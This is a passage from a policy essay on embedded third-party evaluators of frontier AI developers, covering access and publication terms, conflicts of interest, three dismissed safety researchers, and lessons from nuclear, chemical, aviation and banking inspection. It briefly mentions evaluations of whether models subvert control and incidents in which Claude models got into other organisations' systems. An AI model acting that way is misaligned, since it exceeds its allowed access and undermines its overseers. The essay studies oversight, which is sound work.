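| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned |
| Systems | About the same as the company's risk-assessment teams, with exclusions | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
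| Staff | Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak with staff | Approved staff, and others if OpenAI is told | Researchers approved in advance |
| Publication | No veto on findings about risks, incidents or practices | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | A report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined, and METR can challenge it publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

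Under Apollo's unusual rules on conversations, its team cannot publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from a report based on rumors. But the most useful thing an employee can tell an evaluator may be something management does not want to confirm, and sometimes no document records it.

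Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in the most detail. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will explain how this affected its conclusions.

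Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results. The public might therefore never learn of the most worrying findings, because a model that OpenAI considers too dangerous to sell will remain internal. The findings would still reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report and could act on it. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to company executives and then to the committee.

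Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Transluce lists no right to stay if OpenAI wants to end the work early, and Reuters mentions no such right in METR's agreement with Anthropic. Presumably either developer could end the evaluators' work early, but not without people noticing, because the evaluators have announced their plans and people are waiting for their reports.

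### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what worries staff discuss with each other. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

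Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can withhold information from the assessor Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that each assessor has different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies, but the magazine's account of the restrictions comes largely from the assessors' own announcements.

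Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Ahmad's September document had included such a check, of whether staff met the conditions of a safety case. Transluce will see safety case documents, but its task is to judge the company's tests.

OpenAI responded that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. A spokesperson told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request a statement from OpenAI about something they learned informally. Ahmad said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use.

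OpenAI also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they meet the Accord, but Altman promised much more than that. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz fears that the company is retreating from it.

The critics are right about the present terms. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, and it has no obvious reason to play down an arrangement it negotiated. The assessments still have value. Apollo will see checkpoints and training data that no customer can see, and METR can search a very large training run for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. Mowshowitz himself welcomes all four projects. But these are short projects on questions agreed in advance, and Altman had promised access closer to that of a colleague who can follow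 up whatever looks wrong.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, a concern it attributed to researchers at Nightingale. Apollo had already announced in November that its access was limited, so the report may not mean that OpenAI has tightened the terms since. If Apollo cannot reach a clear finding, its right to explain why will be very important.

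### What silence means when a developer has a veto

To see what a publication veto does, suppose inspectors examine 100 developers, 70 safe and 30 unsafe. They detect 24 of the unsafe developers and never wrongly accuse a safe one.

If the inspectors can publish, 24 developers receive an adverse report and 76 do not. Those 76 are the 70 safe developers and the 6 unsafe ones that the inspectors missed. A customer who sees no adverse report about a developer can therefore put the chance that it is safe at 70/76, or about 92 percent.

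Now suppose that developers can block adverse findings and all 24 do so. There are no adverse reports, so the customer's estimate for any developer is 70 percent, the same as if nobody had inspected the developers. The inspectors may still have helped some of the unsafe developers to improve, but members of the public would be wrong to take the lack of adverse reports as reassurance.

Developers might let some bad news out. If they block a share *b* of the 24 adverse findings, the chance that a developer without an adverse report is safe is

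70/(76 + 24*b*)

If they block half, this is 70/88, or about 80 percent.

Poor access can mislead customers as much as a veto. Suppose the inspectors can publish everything but cannot interview staff freely, so they detect only 12 of the 30 unsafe developers. Then 88 developers have no adverse report, 70 of them are safe, and the customer's estimate is again about 80 percent. A developer that wants to avoid bad publicity could therefore give up its veto and limit what the inspectors see instead. Announcing an evaluator's editorial independence is useful only if the evaluator also has good access.

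The public gets much of the information back if inspectors can disclose that a developer blocked a report. A customer who knows which 24 developers have done so can avoid them, even without knowing what the reports contained. Safe developers may also block reports to protect trade secrets, which makes the signal less clear, but the customer still learns a lot. If 10 safe developers do this, 24 of the 34 developers that blocked a report are unsafe, or about 71 percent. Of the 66 that blocked nothing and received no adverse report, 60 are safe, or about 91 percent.

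This is why terms that let inspectors discuss redactions and refusals are valuable. METR can challenge Anthropic's redactions, Transluce can list the requests that OpenAI refused, and Apollo can name the questions it could not answer. Apollo calls this kind of disclosure "meta-transparency". It works best when readers can tell whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion, and Apollo and Transluce both kept the right to tell them.

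### The case for secrecy

The companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A training method may have cost a lot to develop, and an embedded evaluator could learn in a few weeks what would take a rival years to work out. Evaluators work with several developers and can pass on an idea without meaning to. Reuters notes that technology companies normally bar the firms they work with from sharing confidential information. The two companies are also seeking valuations of around a trillion dollars ahead of possible share sales, so a leak could be very expensive.

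Some secrets protect people outside the company. Publishing an unfixed flaw would help criminals, and a detailed account of how a model assists with a biological weapon might help someone build one. Customers did not agree to let evaluators read their data. Anthropic also argues that details of its research could help other developers speed up. This is reasonable, but Anthropic also benefits from keeping those details secret because it wants to stay ahead.

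Letting developers redact inspection reports can lead to better inspections. Suppose 30 of every 100 developers are unsafe, and that developers without a right to redact would show inspectors so little that they detect only 12 of the 30. If developers could redact the evidence, but not the conclusions, they would show inspectors enough to detect 24. The public could then be about 92 percent confident, rather than 80 percent, that a developer without an adverse report is safe. The public is better off with a redacted report from an inspector who saw nearly everything than with a complete report from one who saw very little.

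A redacted report is useful only if the redactions leave its conclusion intact. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be important for judging a model's risk. The length of a model's training run, for example, may help both a competitor and someone assessing how fast the technology is advancing. An evaluator and a developer can disagree in good faith about whether to publish such information, and at present the developer usually wins. A board committee or other referee with no commercial interest could settle these disputes more fairly if it were willing to overrule the company.

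Delays before publication raise a similar problem. It makes sense to give a developer a few weeks to repair a flaw, as security researchers often do. But without a deadline, a developer could hold up a report until people lost interest in it.

Evaluators can also reduce the risk of leaks themselves. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. METR warns staff against betting on public prediction markets about topics on which they may have inside information. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews.

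These precautions weaken the argument for a veto, because they show an evaluator can protect a company's secrets without letting the company control its reports. But they also limit what the public hears informally. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no developer has anything close to a certain capability. The public therefore has little chance of learning from METR's staff what its official reports left out.

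### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

A developer that chooses its evaluators can influence them without censoring what they publish. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". An evaluator that criticises one company too harshly may lose access to others.

The clearest financial conflict involves the consulting firm Accenture. In September, Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and that the two companies have had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A damaging report by Faculty could put some of that business at risk. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should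 not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture does not seem to meet.

Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Nothing suggests that Faculty has softened a finding, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it had, because they cannot see the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work.

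Goodfire has a less obvious conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He takes this as evidence about the firm's motives, and turning down that much money suggests that its leaders value their independence. Even so, an evaluator has a conflict of interest when its client might one day buy it.

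METR takes no money from AI companies, but it still needs their permission to see anything. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, its staff and a colleague from Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. If evaluators feel this pressure even without taking company money, paying them from a neutral fund would not remove it. They would also need a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

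The shortage of qualified people makes these problems harder to fix. METR has staff inside Anthropic and reviews its Risk Reports, and by early October it was investigating incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems. It has now also agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run. An error in METR's methods could therefore affect what the public believes about two of the leading developers. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which help protect trade secrets but may keep scarce experts from working with other companies that need them.

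The best evaluators also have some bargaining power, because a developer that wants a credible report has few organisations to choose from and would look bad if METR or Apollo publicly refused its terms. This may help explain why Anthropic gave up its veto over METR but not over SecureBio. Anthropic may also trust METR more because METR has reviewed it many times.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

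Around the start of October, while evaluators were negotiating these terms, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't tell him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for spending months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

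Balesni said OpenAI told him in their last call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outsiders could be treated the same way.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and spoke of a "significant breach of trust".

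Outsiders cannot tell which account is true. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing details about former employees, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But the researchers say OpenAI did not give them the details either, and Balesni has invited the company to send them any specific concerns in writing. Mowshowitz reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of earlier disputes over how people left the company.

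The effect on inspection depends only partly on who is right. An engineer who sees three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outside evaluators, and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, has reason to say as little as possible to the next evaluator. That makes interviews less useful, even if evaluators have the right to hold them. The protection from retaliation that evaluators asked for in September would also need to cover the employees who talk to them.

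The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's leadership on October 8. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to make sure people can still monitor its models' reasoning, and to support open discussion between its own researchers and outside ones. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed". Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI continued the relationship under a new agreement signed in November, but all three researchers regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

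They had also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Under Apollo's agreement, employees on the approved list can now talk to its team. Other employees can still approach the evaluators, but OpenAI will learn of it early on.

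## Voluntary and mandatory inspection in other industries

AI evaluators need permission from the developers they inspect, and some also take money from them. Inspectors in older industries have faced both problems for decades. The cases below are American nuclear plants and chemical companies, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, garment factories in Bangladesh, Boeing's aircraft and large banks.

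### Nuclear operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to obeying stricter federal rules. By December, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country. No law required them to join, but according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operates a plant has been a member continuously.

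The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It found that an inspection took five to six weeks, two of them at the plant. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors were permanent staff, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The inspectors watched the plant's staff in simulator exercises and examined its maintenance, training and how it corrected known faults. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 sites every two years.

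The utilities funded INPO through annual dues based on how many reactors they owned, and its budget was $99 million in 2010. This funding allowed INPO to match industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of experts that weakens many public inspectorates. A plant could neither lower its dues by getting a better grade nor hire a more lenient inspector.

Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer looked at the grades and charged well-run plants less. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or find equivalent oversight, and none ever tried the alternative. If a company still did not respond, INPO could go to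 its board of directors and finally suspend its membership, which by 2007 it had never needed to do.

INPO did not publish its grades, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had its own inspectors and could close a plant. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the owner proposed a restart plan, a panel of industry experts that INPO had convened called it seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

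The nuclear industry's record improved greatly. INPO reports that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median was above 91 percent and most plants had no such shutdowns. But every plant joined INPO, so there is no group of uninspected plants to compare them with, and the NRC was tightening its own rules over the same period. Operators also gained experience, and they had a financial reason to improve without INPO, because a plant that runs without interruption earns more. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether taking the industry's money compromises it.

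Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, attributes INPO's success to shared liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of other plants must contribute. He argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise they were insuring each other, so each had a reason to care about how the others ran their reactors. This is plausible, though the fear that another accident would close the whole industry may have been enough on its own.

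INPO is the closest precedent for what Musk called "grading each other's homework" in the White House Accord. But it would be hard to copy, because most utilities did not compete much with each other when they founded INPO, and their reactors used a few well-known designs. An engineer lent by one AI developer to inspect another would see secrets worth billions of dollars to their own employer. The oil spill commission heard a milder form of this concern about oil companies, which use more varied technology than nuclear plants. INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run reactor looked like, whereas AI evaluators are still working out what to measure.

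### Chemical companies

The chemical industry started its own programme after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In polls, people blamed the whole industry, not just the company responsible. In October 1989, the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made all its members adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

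Responsible Care had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but set no targets for results. The code on pollution asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in principle satisfy by using less office paper. Nobody from outside inspected the companies. Each assessed itself every year, at its own expense, and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was partly due to competition law, which often limits the penalties that rivals can impose on each other.

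*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether Responsible Care reduced pollution, using emissions data that companies were legally required to report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities.

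A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They based the weights on the amount a company can spill before it must report the accident. A pound of a chemical with a 1-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold.

They also had to avoid confusing large plants with dirty ones. For each year and each branch of the industry, they estimated the emissions *E*\* of a plant with *s* employees as

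*E*\* = *a* + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*s*²

and measured how far the plant's actual emissions were above or below this figure. A plant that emitted more than expected for its size and branch got a positive score. King and Lenox averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and looked at how they changed from year to year.

King and Lenox found that companies with worse scores were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. However, this stricter test relied on little data, because it could only detect an effect among companies that joined or left during the period. The results are therefore better evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed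 them down.

The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. It improved faster after 1990, but members of the programme did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. They also mention a more innocent explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and therefore looked dirtier at the start. Their models explained only a small part of the variation between companies. Routine emissions are also a poor guide to whether a company is likely to have a disaster like Bhopal.

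The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably, citing an analysis that credited it with some success because executives of leading companies put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. King and Lenox's data suggest that this pressure was not enough to improve emissions. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered the criticism by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report said his research with Lenox had directly helped improve Responsible Care.

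Responsible Care resembles the safety frameworks that AI developers promised at Seoul, because in both, companies set their own targets and mostly judge their own progress. Careless companies might be expected to refuse voluntary inspection, but if nobody checks what members do, they have good reason to join, because membership improves their reputation without requiring them to become safer.

### Factories in Gujarat

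Gujarat is one of India's fastest-growing industrial states and contains three of the country's five most polluted rivers. In 1996, its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

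Factories, auditors and the regulator all thought these audit reports were unreliable, despite strong formal safeguards. An auditor could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. A factory that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. But factories in the control group of a later trial paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing the readings.

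Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a randomised trial with the regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

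- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The rest got 40,000.

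Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules. For particulates, a common form of air pollution, the auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors reported 73 percent of factories as just under the limit, low enough to comply but not low enough to look suspicious, when only 19 percent actually were. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings.

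Under the new rules, false reports fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly when the factory did not choose or pay them. The old system therefore failed for reasons beyond the state certifying dishonest auditors.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

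Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of factories that met the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, which left those slightly above them with less to fear from an honest report. The threat was credible because the regulator had cut off water or power to about one in ten of the factories in the year before the trial.

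The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the pay change helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. A factory could still bribe an auditor who was paid a fixed fee but did not fear a recheck. With rechecks alone, an auditor could still win clients by being known as lenient.

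The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the trial. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random.

This case has the best evidence of the six, and it bears directly on laws that would let AI developers choose their auditors. It shows that a mandatory audit can achieve very little if the company hires the auditor and nobody repeats the work. It also suggests that rechecks could deter the lenient auditors Hadfield and Clark worried about. If rechecks raised the chance of losing the licence from 5 to 20 percent in the earlier invented example, the expected cost of leniency would rise from $2.5 million to $10 million.

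Rechecks are harder in AI than in chimney testing, where a second technician can repeat the measurement with the same instrument, because two experts can read the same safety case and disagree in good faith. A second team could still repeat a sample of an evaluator's tests on the same checkpoint. Assigning evaluators at random would also be difficult, because only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and some of them specialise in one kind of risk. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the trial's first year.

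### Garment factories in Bangladesh

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had visited factories in the building on behalf of Western brands, but they checked working conditions, not whether the building was sound.

Within weeks, many brands, most of them European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations. It eventually covered about 1,600 factories. The brands funded it according to how much they bought from the country, and an independent chief inspector ran the inspections. The Accord published its findings on each factory with a plan for repairs. If a factory refused to make the repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from it, but the brands also had to make sure that factories could afford the work.

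The agreement was also legally binding on the brands. If a brand broke its promises, unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. They brought two cases in 2016, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs.

Walmart, Gap and other North American companies did not join the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh and instead set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord's members, they paid engineers to inspect factories and dropped suppliers that would not make repairs. But the companies controlled the Alliance, and unions had no right to take its members to arbitration.

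When the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as its members had planned, both schemes reported that factories had completed about 90% of the required repairs. This is only weak evidence that a binding agreement makes little difference. The figures are self-reported, the schemes had similar technical standards, and many factories supplied brands in both. Alliance members also knew that journalists and unions would compare them with the Accord, so the binding agreement may have improved the voluntary one.

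The Accord shows that companies can make a promise legally binding without waiting for a legislature. AI developers could sign a contract that lets an outside body take them to arbitration for shutting out an evaluator. The White House Accord gives nobody this right. The brands' position is harder to copy, because they were promising to have other companies inspected, and a brand can replace a bad factory more easily than a developer can give up its best model. Large customers of AI developers are in a position closer to the brands', and they could agree to buy only from developers that accept inspection.

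### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so for decades it has let some of the manufacturers' employees approve technical work on its behalf. The oil spill commission described this as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. It also noted that accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying at least ten times as much.

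The commission wrote this before the 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know this when they decided what training pilots needed.

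Boeing appointed and paid the employees who did the FAA's work. In its final report, published in September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that some of them had failed to pass on safety concerns to the FAA. The committee also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure. FAA officials had legal power over the aircraft throughout, but they depended on Boeing to tell them which parts deserved attention.

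The large penalties and the reform that followed the crashes came too late to keep the 737 MAX from entering service. Regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months in the United States and longer in some countries, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Congress also gave the FAA a say in who represents it inside manufacturers.

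Two crashes show how delegating certification to a manufacturer's staff can fail when the public authority no longer understands the product well enough to notice what the company has left out. They do not show that delegation always makes aircraft more dangerous, since flying became much safer over decades of the same practice. A law that let AI developers' own staff certify models would be especially risky, because developers know much more about their models than any government does. An important difference is that embedded evaluators do not work for the developer, but they still depend on it to tell them what changed after they tested a model, as METR found with GPT-4.

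### Bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. According to the French technology site Clubic, the company reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour in time. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keep teams of examiners assigned to the largest banks, some of them on site. Banks pay much of the cost through compulsory fees. The examiners can demand almost any record, and their agencies can fine a bank, limit its growth or remove its managers. Unlike METR, the examiners have a legal right to stay and keep most of their findings secret.

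Examiners worked inside some of the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis but did not stop those banks from taking enormous risks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. A review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks and hesitated to challenge them. Some institutions could also choose their regulator. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised and had a reputation for lenient supervision.

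Investment banks had even weaker supervision. The oil spill commission describes a voluntary programme, started by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2004, that left banks such as Bear Stearns to assess much of their own risk. The regulator's chairman ended it in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve's own review, published the following month, found that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but did not make it fix them fast enough.

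These failures are easier to see than the successes, because a bank that quietly corrects a problem does not make the news. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, three economists at the New York Fed, found in a 2020 paper that banks receiving more attention from supervisors held safer loans and did not grow more slowly. Resident examiners may therefore make an ordinary bank safer even if they sometimes miss or tolerate the risks that cause a crisis.

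METR has much less power over Anthropic than bank examiners had over Silicon Valley Bank, and even they did not get their warnings acted on in time. Unlike those examiners, METR can warn the public. A public warning might have put pressure on the bank sooner, but it might also have started the run on deposits, which is one reason banking regulators keep their findings secret. That reason doesn't apply to AI developers, because they have no depositors.

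### What the cases have in common

These six cases do not prove a general law about inspection. They are famous, mostly because of a disaster or an unusual success, and many other industries have inspectors who are less well known. Only Gujarat had a randomised trial. King and Lenox had a comparison group, but firms chose which group to be in. Much of the remaining evidence comes from improvements over time or from investigations after something went wrong.

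With that caution, the cases can be compared on four features that might explain why some inspectors had more influence than others.

| Case | Independent payment | Shared liability for one firm's accident | Regulator in reserve | Real penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Partly: compulsory dues for members | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | No outside inspectors | Reputation only | Not for its codes | Expulsion, never used |
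| Gujarat, old rules | No | No | Yes, but it ignored most audits | Rarely because of an audit |
| Gujarat, new rules | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for the worst polluters |
| Bangladesh Accord | Brands paid, not factories | Reputation only | Weak, but courts could enforce it | Lost orders; arbitration |
| Bangladesh Alliance | Brands paid, not factories | Reputation only | Weak | Lost orders for factories |
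| Boeing | No | No | Yes, but it relied on Boeing | Yes, after the crashes |
| Banks | Compulsory fees | Partly, through deposit insurance | The regulator inspects | Yes, but often late |
| Frontier AI in the US, late 2026 | Sometimes | Reputation only | No federal inspector with legal access | Mostly reputation |

The AI industry has made the most progress on independent payment, since METR already charges no fee for its work. Clubic reports that Anthropic, which pays Accenture itself, thinks the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. A central fund like the one in Gujarat would be relatively easy to set up, because a few very rich developers could pay into it. But if developers still chose which evaluators to admit, the fund would fix only part of the problem.

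Developers do not share liability for each other's accidents, though one company's failure damages the reputation of the rest. A legislature could change this by making the company responsible for an accident pay the first $1 billion of damage and dividing the rest equally among, for example, five developers, including that company. An accident that caused $11 billion of damage would then cost the responsible company $3 billion and each of the others $2 billion, so all of them would have reason to want their rivals inspected. But the responsible company would pay $3 billion instead of $11 billion, so it would have less reason to be careful. Utilities face a similar trade-off, which INPO's inspections and the insurer's premiums help to offset. A catastrophe could also cost more than all the developers together could pay.

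The cases most strongly support having a regulator ready to step in. INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom mattered because the NRC could keep the plant closed, and King and Lenox cite this backing as a reason INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. Owners of the dirtiest factories in Gujarat feared honest audits because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Without a regulator, a voluntary scheme can even do harm by making a law seem unnecessary. The oil spill commission gives the example of coal ash, which the Environmental Protection Agency left to a voluntary plan by the electricity companies. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

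No American regulator oversees AI developers the way the NRC oversees nuclear plants. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. An evaluator that found problems like those at Peach Bottom in an AI company could publish a warning, but could not ask a federal inspector to enter the company and stop the work.

A penalty also has to come early enough to change what a company does. Boeing paid heavily, but only after 346 people had died, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had strong powers but used them too slowly. The nuclear insurer's premiums work better because a badly run plant pays more before it has an accident. Insurers could likewise charge AI developers more if they refuse inspection. But insurers would first need a reliable way to grade developers, and a company worth a trillion dollars might go without insurance unless a law required it.

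## Inspection by public authorities

Depending on the law, public authorities can demand documents, make people testify, test a model over its developer's objection, and punish a refusal or a false answer. A developer that refuses a request from METR or Apollo Research risks some embarrassment rather than a legal penalty.

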